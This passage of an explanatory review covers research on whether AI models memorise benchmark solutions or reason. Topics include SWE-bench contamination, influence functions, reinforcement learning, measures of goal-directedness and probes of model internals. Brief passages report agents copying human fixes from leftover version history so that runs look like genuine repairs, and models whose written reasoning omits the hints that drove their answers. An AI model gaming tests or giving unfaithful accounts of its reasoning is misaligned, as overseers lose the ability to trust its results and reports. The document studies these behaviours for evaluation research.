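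| A habit | Checking a result, or giving up an approach that is failing | Adding the habit in training changes how well the model learns afterwards | Which approach to take, and the facts of the case |

### Remembered bug fixes

Most tests of recall use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 popular open-source Python projects. The issues, the code and the human fixes are public, so they may be in a model's training data.

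Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, without the code or list of files that a programmer would normally need, and asked which file needed changing. The models named a correct file for 60 to 76 per cent of the issues. Some issue texts mention the file, but OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten, still scored 70 per cent when the researchers excluded issues that contained file paths or import statements.

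A model that knows how a project is organised can often guess the right file without remembering the issue. Liang and colleagues therefore also tested models on newer issues from the same projects and on issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas. In the paper's chart, accuracy averages 67 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and about 50 per cent on each of the other two sets. Knowledge of the projects should have helped nearly as much with the newer issues, so the gap suggests that the models remembered particular issues. In the text, they report higher accuracies for the newer issues than the chart shows, and conclude that the models also do better on the projects in SWE-bench. Clearer descriptions may explain a little of the gap, because engineers chose the Verified issues partly for clarity, but the models also averaged more than 60 per cent on older SWE-bench issues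 outside that set.

In another test, the models saw only the code just before the lines a human had changed. They wrote at least one changed passage exactly as the human had for 11.7 to 31.6 per cent of the issues, depending on the model, with Claude 4 Opus the highest. This is weaker evidence of copying, because a short passage can be easy to guess and the researchers did not run the test on newer code for comparison.

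OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that newer models could reproduce some fixes on request. For each task, GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they knew. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new line of code and its exact position in the file. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them, so another model checked for this and staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 fixes each model remembered.

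Badly designed tests provided further evidence of copying. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions. An agent working only from the issue and the code would be unlikely to choose that name, however good it was at programming. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue did not explicitly request, and the model's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

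An agent can also copy a solution it hasn't memorized. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes models that found the human fix in the project's version history, which the test environment had left accessible, and used it verbatim. Such a run may look like careful investigation leading to a correct repair, and a test of the model's memory would not detect the copying.

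### Disguising the code

A model that can reproduce a fix from memory doesn't necessarily rely on it while working. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of familiarity by disguising the projects. Their software rewords the issue, renames files, classes and functions, reorders definitions, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behavior. In Django, for example, "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The software changes the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, and the tests remain the same.

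Before disguising anything, the researchers revealed each issue to the models piece by piece and checked whether the replies contained details that the prompt had not yet given. Every model showed clear signs of remembering more than 65 per cent of the issues, and each recalled part of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18 per cent of them.

The table shows the effect of the full disguise. Gemini's results cover only the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memory.

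| Model | Solved, original | Solved, disguised | Actions, original | Actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |

When the projects were disguised, the models kept between 75 and 92 per cent of their original success rates but took many more actions. More than 80 per cent of the extra actions by DeepSeek-v4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini were spent moving around the project, searching, reading and running small experiments. On one Django issue, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 in the disguised version, and ended with the same fix. Familiarity with the project had shortened the agent's search, but it could find the fix without that familiarity.

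Renaming caused most of the drop in performance, while rewording the issue had little effect. New names could slow down any programmer, though, because "QuerySet" describes its purpose better than "LedgerSuite" does. To check for this, Chen and colleagues also disguised 110 issues created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27 per cent of them with or without the disguise.

That result is less conclusive than it looks because the percentage corresponds to only 19 issues. A loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five issues, which chance could easily hide. The number of actions is more informative. It rose by 8 per cent on the new issues and 76 per cent on the old ones. If the disguise had merely made the code confusing, the number of actions should have risen by similar proportions on both.

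Outside programming, *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real people, places and other familiar entities in reasoning questions with fictitious ones. Models did significantly worse on the altered questions, but direct recall of facts was not the main form of bias in recent models. A lower score after such changes therefore doesn't prove that a model had recalled the original answers from memory, because familiar material may also be easier to reason about.

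Changing the problem is a stricter test, because a remembered solution is then wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made small changes to the conditions of well-known elementary problems, and the performance of leading models fell by more than half in some cases. Extra instructions and worked examples did not fix this. The questions were in Chinese and the models date from early 2025, so the size of the drop may differ in other languages or in current models. Reusing a remembered solution on a changed problem resembles the false analogies that models drew with arcade games in ARC-AGI-3.

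### Tracing an answer to training documents

To find out whether a model has learned a procedure, researchers can look for the training documents that affected its answer. The direct method would be to remove one document, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changed. But retraining a large model for every document would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the change with influence functions.

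The estimate starts from the trained weights $\theta$ and works out how they would shift if one document $x$ counted slightly more in training. It then works out how that shift would affect the answer:

$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x,\theta).$$

Here $L(x,\theta)$ is the model's error in predicting the document, and its gradient $\nabla L$ shows how each weight affects that error. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error. Its inverse adjusts for how much each change to the weights would disturb the model's predictions on other documents. The function $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, and its gradient shows how each weight affects it. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely. A score of 1 means the log-probability rose by 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as probable.

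Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. For the mathematical questions, the model wrote out its steps. The researchers then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced each answer.

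If a model retrieves a stored answer, the documents that contain the answer should be among the most influential. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For the mathematical questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The sample of documents contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents were not among the most influential.

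The influential documents for mathematics tended to show how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that explained the method in equations or code. One was a JavaScript function that subtracts the coordinates of two points and divides the results. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning.

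The models seem to have imitated a procedure they learned from many documents, applying it to new numbers without recalling the solution.

The documents that mattered most may have been too rare to appear in the sample, which was a small part of the training data. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the documents they found were so clearly relevant and had similar effects on related questions. They also tested the method by removing influential documents from a smaller set of training data and retraining a model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

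These were short calculations by models without tools. An agent that debugs a program has to choose each step in response to new error messages, and reinforcement learning may have changed how it does so. Ruis and colleagues did not trace the effects of training after the initial stage, so their results make it plausible, but do not show, that an agent's debugging routine comes from human examples.

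### Habits that help a model learn

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning habits using Countdown, a game where players combine numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Both began with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30 per cent.

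The researchers looked for four kinds of behaviour in the models' written reasoning:

- Verification is checking an intermediate result.
- Backtracking is abandoning an approach that is not working.
- Subgoal setting is dividing the problem into smaller steps.
- Backward chaining is working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before the reinforcement learning started. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers trained Llama on Countdown examples that displayed the behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. When the examples contained empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, it scored only 30 to 35 per cent, so the benefit did not come simply from writing longer answers.

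Llama also improved just as much when every example ended in a wrong answer. In such an example, the solver might add 30 and 25, see that 55 is too high, go back and try something else, and still miss the target. Memorising these solutions could not have helped Llama, because they were wrong. Llama had picked up a way of working, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the attempts in which it led to a correct answer.

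Reinforcement learning also changed the four habits. Llama had first been trained on examples of all four, and during reinforcement learning it checked its work and backtracked more often but set fewer subgoals and worked backwards less. Qwen at first commented on its attempts, noting for example that 8 × 35 was too high. Later in training it tried calculations without comment until one worked. Its search became more successful but read somewhat less like a human explanation, so the style of an agent's reasoning is a poor guide to how much of it was copied from people.

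Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the examples, so Llama was copying another model's reasoning. But in a further experiment, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama additional training on mathematical web documents curated to contain more of these behaviours. Llama also matched Qwen's improvement after this training, which is better evidence that a model can acquire useful habits from general training text. The experiments covered two small models and one game, so they don't show that larger agents depend on the same four habits.

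### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

Gandhi and colleagues state that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. If that is right, trial and error during training makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but gives it no new abilities. The alternative is that reinforcement learning can build abilities that the original model (the base model) did not have.

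A higher success rate on single attempts fits both views. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts and the trained model solves it in 80 per cent. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 72 per cent chance of at least one success, and with 1,024, success is almost certain. Training made success much more frequent on a problem the base model could already solve.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base and trained models by pass@k with large values of $k$ to find which problems a model can solve at all, which its average performance does not show. The paper argues that if training extends a model's reasoning, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model even when both have many attempts. It reports that base models already produced correct outputs when given 128 or 1,024 attempts.

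Training can even reduce the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems 1 per cent of the time. If training raises the rate to 80 per cent on eight of them but lowers it to zero on the other two, the average success rate on one attempt rises from 1 to 64 per cent, while the share solved within 1,024 attempts falls from almost 100 per cent to 80. The agents that explored less after reinforcement learning on household tasks may have narrowed their behaviour in a similar way.

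Wrong reasoning can produce a right answer by luck, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. To account for this, the paper includes manual checks of mathematical solutions. It also includes programming tasks, where a program has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess is much less likely.

Even so, failure in 1,024 attempts does not prove that a base model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average has only about a 10 per cent chance of solving it within 1,024. In principle, a language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. Asking whether a model can solve a problem therefore makes sense only for a given number of attempts.

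Combining steps also makes the difference between amplifying an old ability and creating a new one less clear. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each right 30 per cent of the time. It would complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 90 per cent per step, it would solve the whole problem 35 per cent of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice it could not solve the whole problem until it was trained. Training that moves gradually from easy to hard problems could repeat this process many times, so comparing one trained model with its base does not show how far such training can go.

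The case for amplification is most convincing about how reinforcement learning begins, because training needs some successes to reward. Llama's results show how little a model may gain when it lacks useful habits. The case for a fixed ceiling is much weaker, because pass@k measures what one base model achieves within one budget, which is weak evidence of how far longer training could go. A good test would be to invent new problems that the base model fails even after a very large number of attempts, then train it on easier problems of the same kind. If the trained model regularly solved the hard problems, amplification would no longer be a very informative description of what training did.

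### Imitating a learner

Imitation and learning can also be part of the same process. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) describes how to train a network on records of another algorithm's learning. The researchers first run a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and save its whole history on each, from clumsy early attempts to skilled later ones. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each next action from the history so far.

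Copying an expert's finished performance would teach the network what to do in the tasks the expert had mastered. But the actions in the histories get better over time, so to predict them accurately, the network has to produce a slightly better policy than the one its recent history shows.

For the lock with 1,000 codes, a network trained only on the final, correct guesses for other locks would not learn to use the signal that a guess was too high. But one trained on complete records of people halving the range would have to use that signal to predict the next guess. On a new lock, it would halve the range in the same way and find a code that appeared nowhere in its training.

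After training, the network improved at reinforcement learning tasks using only its growing history. It did so in several environments, including some with rare rewards and some where it saw only images. It also needed less experience than the algorithm it had imitated. By the definitions used here, it was both imitating a procedure and learning in context.

The experiment shows that this combination is possible, but language models may not learn to learn in the same way. Their training data includes forum discussions of bugs and records of successive changes to programs, which could serve as histories of improvement, though they are much less orderly. In the bank-query experiment, a model learned the meaning of arbitrary labels from rewards. This shows that language models can also improve in context, but it doesn't show where they acquired the ability.

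### Problems with no known answer

One way to rule out recall is to use problems that nobody has solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that Bloom chose because they were open in August 2026 and he considered them difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

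The agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. It can work for up to 72 hours and spend up to $300, using mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022, but it has no internet access. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, reports one attempt per problem by each of five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

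Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, which brought the total to five. The table covers all attempts, including the official ones.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
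| 126 | Primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Networks that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra could not have memorised a published solution if none existed. An obscure paper might contain an overlooked solution, but this is less likely for problems that have attracted so much attention. Problem 1, for example, dates from 1931, and mathematicians had repeatedly published partial results on it.

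Repeated solutions to the same problem are further evidence against recitation. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the four proofs of problem 126 contained three distinct arguments, as did the six disproofs of problem 74. The arguments for problem 126 also established results of different strength. An agent reciting one stored proof would be more likely to produce the same argument each time. The two disproofs of problem 1 apparently did use the same argument.

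But a new result can still come from known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a range of possibilities. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results and techniques in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Astra's short proof of problem 548, which had been open since 1962, uses a standard technique in this branch of mathematics, counting the same set of arrangements in two ways. Astra solved the problem through its choice of what to count.

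Mathematicians also build on known techniques, so reusing them does not make Astra's work less goal-directed. It will take longer to judge how much of the work is original. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and it is still unclear how that proof relates to the substantial earlier work on the problem.

The results also do not show how much Astra learned from failure within each attempt. It could test parts of a proof in Lean and revise them for hours, but Epoch did not run a control without that feedback. Starting again rarely helped with problems Astra had not solved. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, between two and five on each, and all failed.

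The problems will become less useful for ruling out recall as people publish solutions. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from one OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. All the models Epoch had tested by then had training data from before any of these solutions. A later model might have been trained on the proofs, so a fair comparison would have to leave out the problems solved before its training data ended.

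## Is the agent pursuing a goal, and can that be seen inside the model?

Whether an agent reaches a goal does not show whether it was pursuing that goal. An agent wandering at random would usually get out of a maze with many exits. A capable agent may fail because it stopped too early or skipped a step, and an agent that tried hard may fail because it was mistaken about where it was. Researchers have therefore tried to calculate how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour, and have looked inside models for traces of beliefs and plans.

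### Two ways to measure goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's results with the best that its own abilities would allow:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}.$$

Here $R$ is the agent's average total reward, $R_0$ is the average for an agent that acts uniformly at random, and $R_c$ is the average for an agent that makes full use of the same abilities. A random agent scores 0, and an agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if it often fails. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated what the agent could do.

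MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead calculate how much better a goal predicts an agent's behaviour than uniform guessing does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it will do. For a single decision, they predict that the agent takes action $a$ with probability

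$$p_\beta(a)=\frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected utility of the action, a number for how well it serves the goal. When $\beta$ is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes almost certain. Of all the policies that earn a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible about the agent. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the agent's actual choices best:

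$$\text{MEG}=\max_\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln p_\beta(a)-\ln\frac{1}{N}\right].$$

$N$ is the number of possible actions, and the average is over what the agent really does. A random agent again scores 0.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. It gets +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives those moves a probability of 0.8, and MEG is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19. On Everitt's measure, the mouse's average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, random movement earns 0, and a mouse that always knew where the cheese was could earn 1, so the score is 0.6.

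| Moves towards the cheese | Everitt's measure, if the mouse always knows where the cheese is | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0% | −1 | 0.69 |

Now suppose the mouse's sense of smell is right only 80 per cent of the time. The best average reward it can get is then 0.6, so its score on Everitt's measure rises to 1, while its MEG stays at 0.19. Everitt's measure separates trying from ability, but only if the researchers know what the agent is capable of. MEG doesn't require this knowledge, but it gives a low score to a clumsy agent that tries hard. As the last row shows, MEG also scores always avoiding the cheese as highly as always reaching it, because neither is likely to happen by accident.

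MEG scores are also lower for easy goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents that followed the best possible policy in a small grid world. When the researchers enlarged the target area, the agents' scores fell because more of the other possible policies would also have reached it.

The result depends heavily on which goals the researchers consider. If an agent's own actions can count as its goal, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against the text it writes would not be very insightful. Similarly, an agent stuck in a Tower of Hanoi loop could score highly for the goal of visiting the positions in its loop.

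### Capable agents that stop measuring

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The agent could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so it needed several to get a good estimate.

| Task | What the agent has to do |
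|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers that are as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Choose such a division and build it, although a fifth of actions change at random and irrelevant text sometimes appears |
| Combined | Do the same, but measure the blocks first |

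To estimate what each model could achieve, the researchers tested the necessary skills separately. For the information-gathering task, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of this size to the true heights, chose the two blocks that seemed tallest and calculated the tower's true height.

Most models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their results are too uncertain to show whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without doing so. The Gemma models in the bandit experiments also failed to act on what they knew.

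The longer input of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. Models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the measure captures something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse. Even with encouragement, the model still performed well below what its skills allowed.

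Everitt and colleagues describe the shortfall as an unwillingness to take enough measurements, but the models may have been pursuing other goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, which conflicts with measuring the same block ten times. The method also assumes that models do their best on the small tests. If a model was careless there too, the method would underestimate its capability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The scores are also weak evidence about current agents, because the models date from early 2025 or before and the researchers could not systematically test reasoning models, which invented the environment's replies too often.

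### Following one agent through a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and the activity inside its model. The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model with published weights, and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. At each step, it saw the whole map as text and chose to move up, down, left or right. The maps ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes with only one route between any two squares.

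The researchers used a path-finding program to calculate the best moves from each position. GPT-OSS-20B chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest maps and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It chose one every time on open floors and 66.6 per cent of the time in the mazes. In a maze, only one of the four moves is best, so an agent moving at random would choose it 25 per cent of the time.

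They then changed the maps without changing the difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them, swapping their rows and columns, or exchanging the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance. The agent's moves must have depended on where the goal was. If the original maps had a regular layout, such as a goal that was always at the bottom right, an agent following a fixed routine would have done worse on the changed maps. If the layouts were random, such an agent would have done equally well before and after the changes, but it could not have achieved such high accuracy.

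The agent could also handle an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But a key could distract it when there was no door to open. It picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

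Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, imitation interfered with the stated goal. The prompt may also have contributed, because it included detailed instructions about keys and doors even when the map had no door.

Since the agent could see the whole map, it did not have to explore. When the researchers hid distant cells, both GPT-OSS-20B and the far more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The models reasoned mostly about their current position and largely ignored earlier moves. The main results are therefore about how an agent pursues a goal it can see, which is easier than finding one by trial and error.

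### Reading a map from the network

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate classifier that learns to predict some fact from these numbers. Arghal and colleagues gave their probe the coordinates of one cell and the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe then predicted whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. They repeated this for every cell to build what they call a cognitive map, a term from the psychologist Edward Tolman's work on rats in the 1940s.

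On 11 × 11 maps, the probe classified 75.7 per cent of cells correctly. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations classified 39.1 per cent correctly, so the model does not seem to store the map in a simple form. The better probe correctly labelled the goal's cell 83 to 99 per cent of the time and the agent's cell 72 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the map, but it also gave these labels to neighbouring cells. Its top prediction for either position was less than two steps off on average. It identified walls less reliably.

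On average, 57.9 per cent of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real map were right on this blurred, decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the surroundings rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This conclusion is plausible, but the decoded map predicted the agent's moves less accurately than the real map did. Averaged over the map sizes, about 87 per cent of moves were best moves on the real map and 82.5 per cent were best moves on the decoded map. If the decoded map accurately represented the agent's beliefs, it should have predicted the moves better than the real map, so the probe was probably adding its own errors. When the researchers allowed for several likely positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fit the moves better than the real map, but partly because allowing more positions makes more moves count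 as best.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so later predictions could not depend on earlier ones. Using activations from before the model reasoned, it got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for uniform guessing, and all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent. But uniform guessing is an easy baseline to beat, because an agent crossing a map often moves several times in the same direction. A probe that decoded only the rough direction of the goal would also do much better than 0.1 per cent.

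After the model reasoned, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while accuracy in predicting the first move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. For sequences of five moves or more, predictions were more accurate when the probe used activations from before the reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider surroundings to the next move. The model could still use the map, which remained in the prompt.

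### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it. The map was in the prompt, so traces of it could appear in the activations whether or not they affected the agent's choice. A probe can also compute part of the result itself, especially if it is a neural network. To show that the information matters, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes in the expected way.

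Arghal and colleagues tried this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They made pairs of 7 × 7 maps with the agent or the goal in a different position, so that the best move differed. Copying a single layer's activations never changed the agent's move in 456 trials. Copying every layer at once did change it, at least at the tokens for the map and just before the answer. But copying every layer at the map's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other map, so it reveals little about how the model uses the information. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the agent chooses its moves using the map that the probe decoded.

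### Looking for a search inside Llama

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked for a particular procedure inside Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt described a few rooms branching off a lobby, and the model had to say whether a given path led to the goal room. It answered yes or no without written reasoning.

Standard search programs can solve such problems in two ways. Breadth-first search checks every room one door away, then every room two doors away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it tries another. Eberle and colleagues tested whether each of the model's 32 layers carries out one step of such a search. For each layer, they found the two rooms with the most similar activations and treated that pair as the layer's step. They compared the resulting sequence with every order in which either kind of search could have visited the rooms. On average,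 18 per cent of the steps matched breadth-first search and 24 per cent matched depth-first search, a poor fit for both.

Eberle and colleagues also measured the model's attention, the weight it gives to earlier parts of its input. In 14 of the 32 layers, the model gave significantly more weight to the rooms on the correct path, and in three it gave more to the other rooms. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama showed a similar pattern. They conclude that the model shifted gradually towards the right path and did not search exhaustively.

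The test assumed that each layer performs one step, so it could have missed a search that took another form. It also used only one small network of rooms. Agents that reason in writing can search in their text, as the models playing the Game of 24 did, and this experiment would not detect that.

### A signal for unexpected rewards

An agent that learns by trial and error should respond when a result is better or worse than it expected. Many reinforcement learning programs do this by calculating a prediction error:

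$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

The program expects a total future reward of $Q(s,a)$ from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. It then receives a reward $r$ and reaches a new situation $s'$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the program expected 5 points from its last move and got 8, the error is 3, and it raises its estimate for that move. Neuroscientists have linked similar error signals in animals to the brain chemical dopamine.

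Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched for such a signal in Llama 3 70B. In one game, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, for no reward, and then chose again to receive points. It played this game 100 times, for 30 rounds each time, with random choices in the first seven rounds to show it a range of outcomes. It scored well above chance and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. A learning program that counted future rewards predicted the larger model's choices better than one that counted only immediate rewards. A rule that repeated earlier choices predicted them worse than chance.

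The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that translate a layer's activations into a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature's activity correlated with the learning program's prediction errors at 0.58. This correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation and was the highest among many features, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But when the researchers set this feature to zero, the model did significantly worse at the game and its choices became less like the learning program's. Setting the feature with the weakest correlation to zero did not make the model's choices less like the program's.

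In another test, Llama had to predict a learning program's moves in a 5 × 5 grid. It predicted them better when the record contained the program's real rewards than when the rewards were random, so it was not just copying the pattern of moves. Turning off four features that closely followed the prediction errors made Llama's predictions much worse, while turning off four unrelated features had little effect.

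These interventions provide the causal evidence that Arghal's probes lacked. They suggest that Llama learned from outcomes during the task and depended on an internal signal to do so. The control turned off the least related features, which may have had nothing to do with the game. A stricter control would turn off features that respond to rewards but not to surprise. The prompt told the model to maximise its reward, so the study examines how the model learned to reach a given goal, not whether it had one of its own.

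### Can written reasoning show an agent's purpose?

Written reasoning is much easier to inspect than activations, but it can leave out what determined the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several experiments in which models based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task.

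In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested when two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, settled on their answers to multiple-choice questions. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations at each point in the reasoning. They also interrupted the reasoning to make the model answer immediately, and used another language model to check whether the text so far had reached an answer.

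On fairly easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could predict the final answer long before it was apparent in the text. When DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the term "New World Order", the probe predicted the model's answer with more than 90 per cent confidence from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On difficult science questions, the probes and the reader of the text became more accurate at a similar pace, particularly for DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that the models were still working out the answer as they wrote.

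On the easier questions, stopping the reasoning as soon as a probe's confidence reached 95 per cent cut token use by 68 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. Much of that reasoning was therefore not needed to reach the answer.

Boppana and colleagues also examined the points where a model seemed to change its mind, such as by backtracking or announcing a sudden realisation. They write in their abstract that these points occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed large shifts in belief. The difference is less clear-cut in their results for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, where such points made up 2 per cent of the steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5 per cent in the rest. They also found no consistent relationship between when these points occurred and when the probe's prediction changed. A passage where a model rejects one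 idea and tries another may therefore describe a real change, but it may also appear when the model was confident of its answer throughout.

These models were answering questions, not acting as agents, but the results suggest that an agent's reasoning is most informative on tasks it could not do without writing out its reasoning, or when it has to rely on what it wrote earlier, as Astra did with its notes in ARC-AGI-3. Even then, the agent may not act on what it writes, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the blocks. Researchers could test a stated purpose by editing that part of the reasoning and checking whether the agent's next actions change to match.
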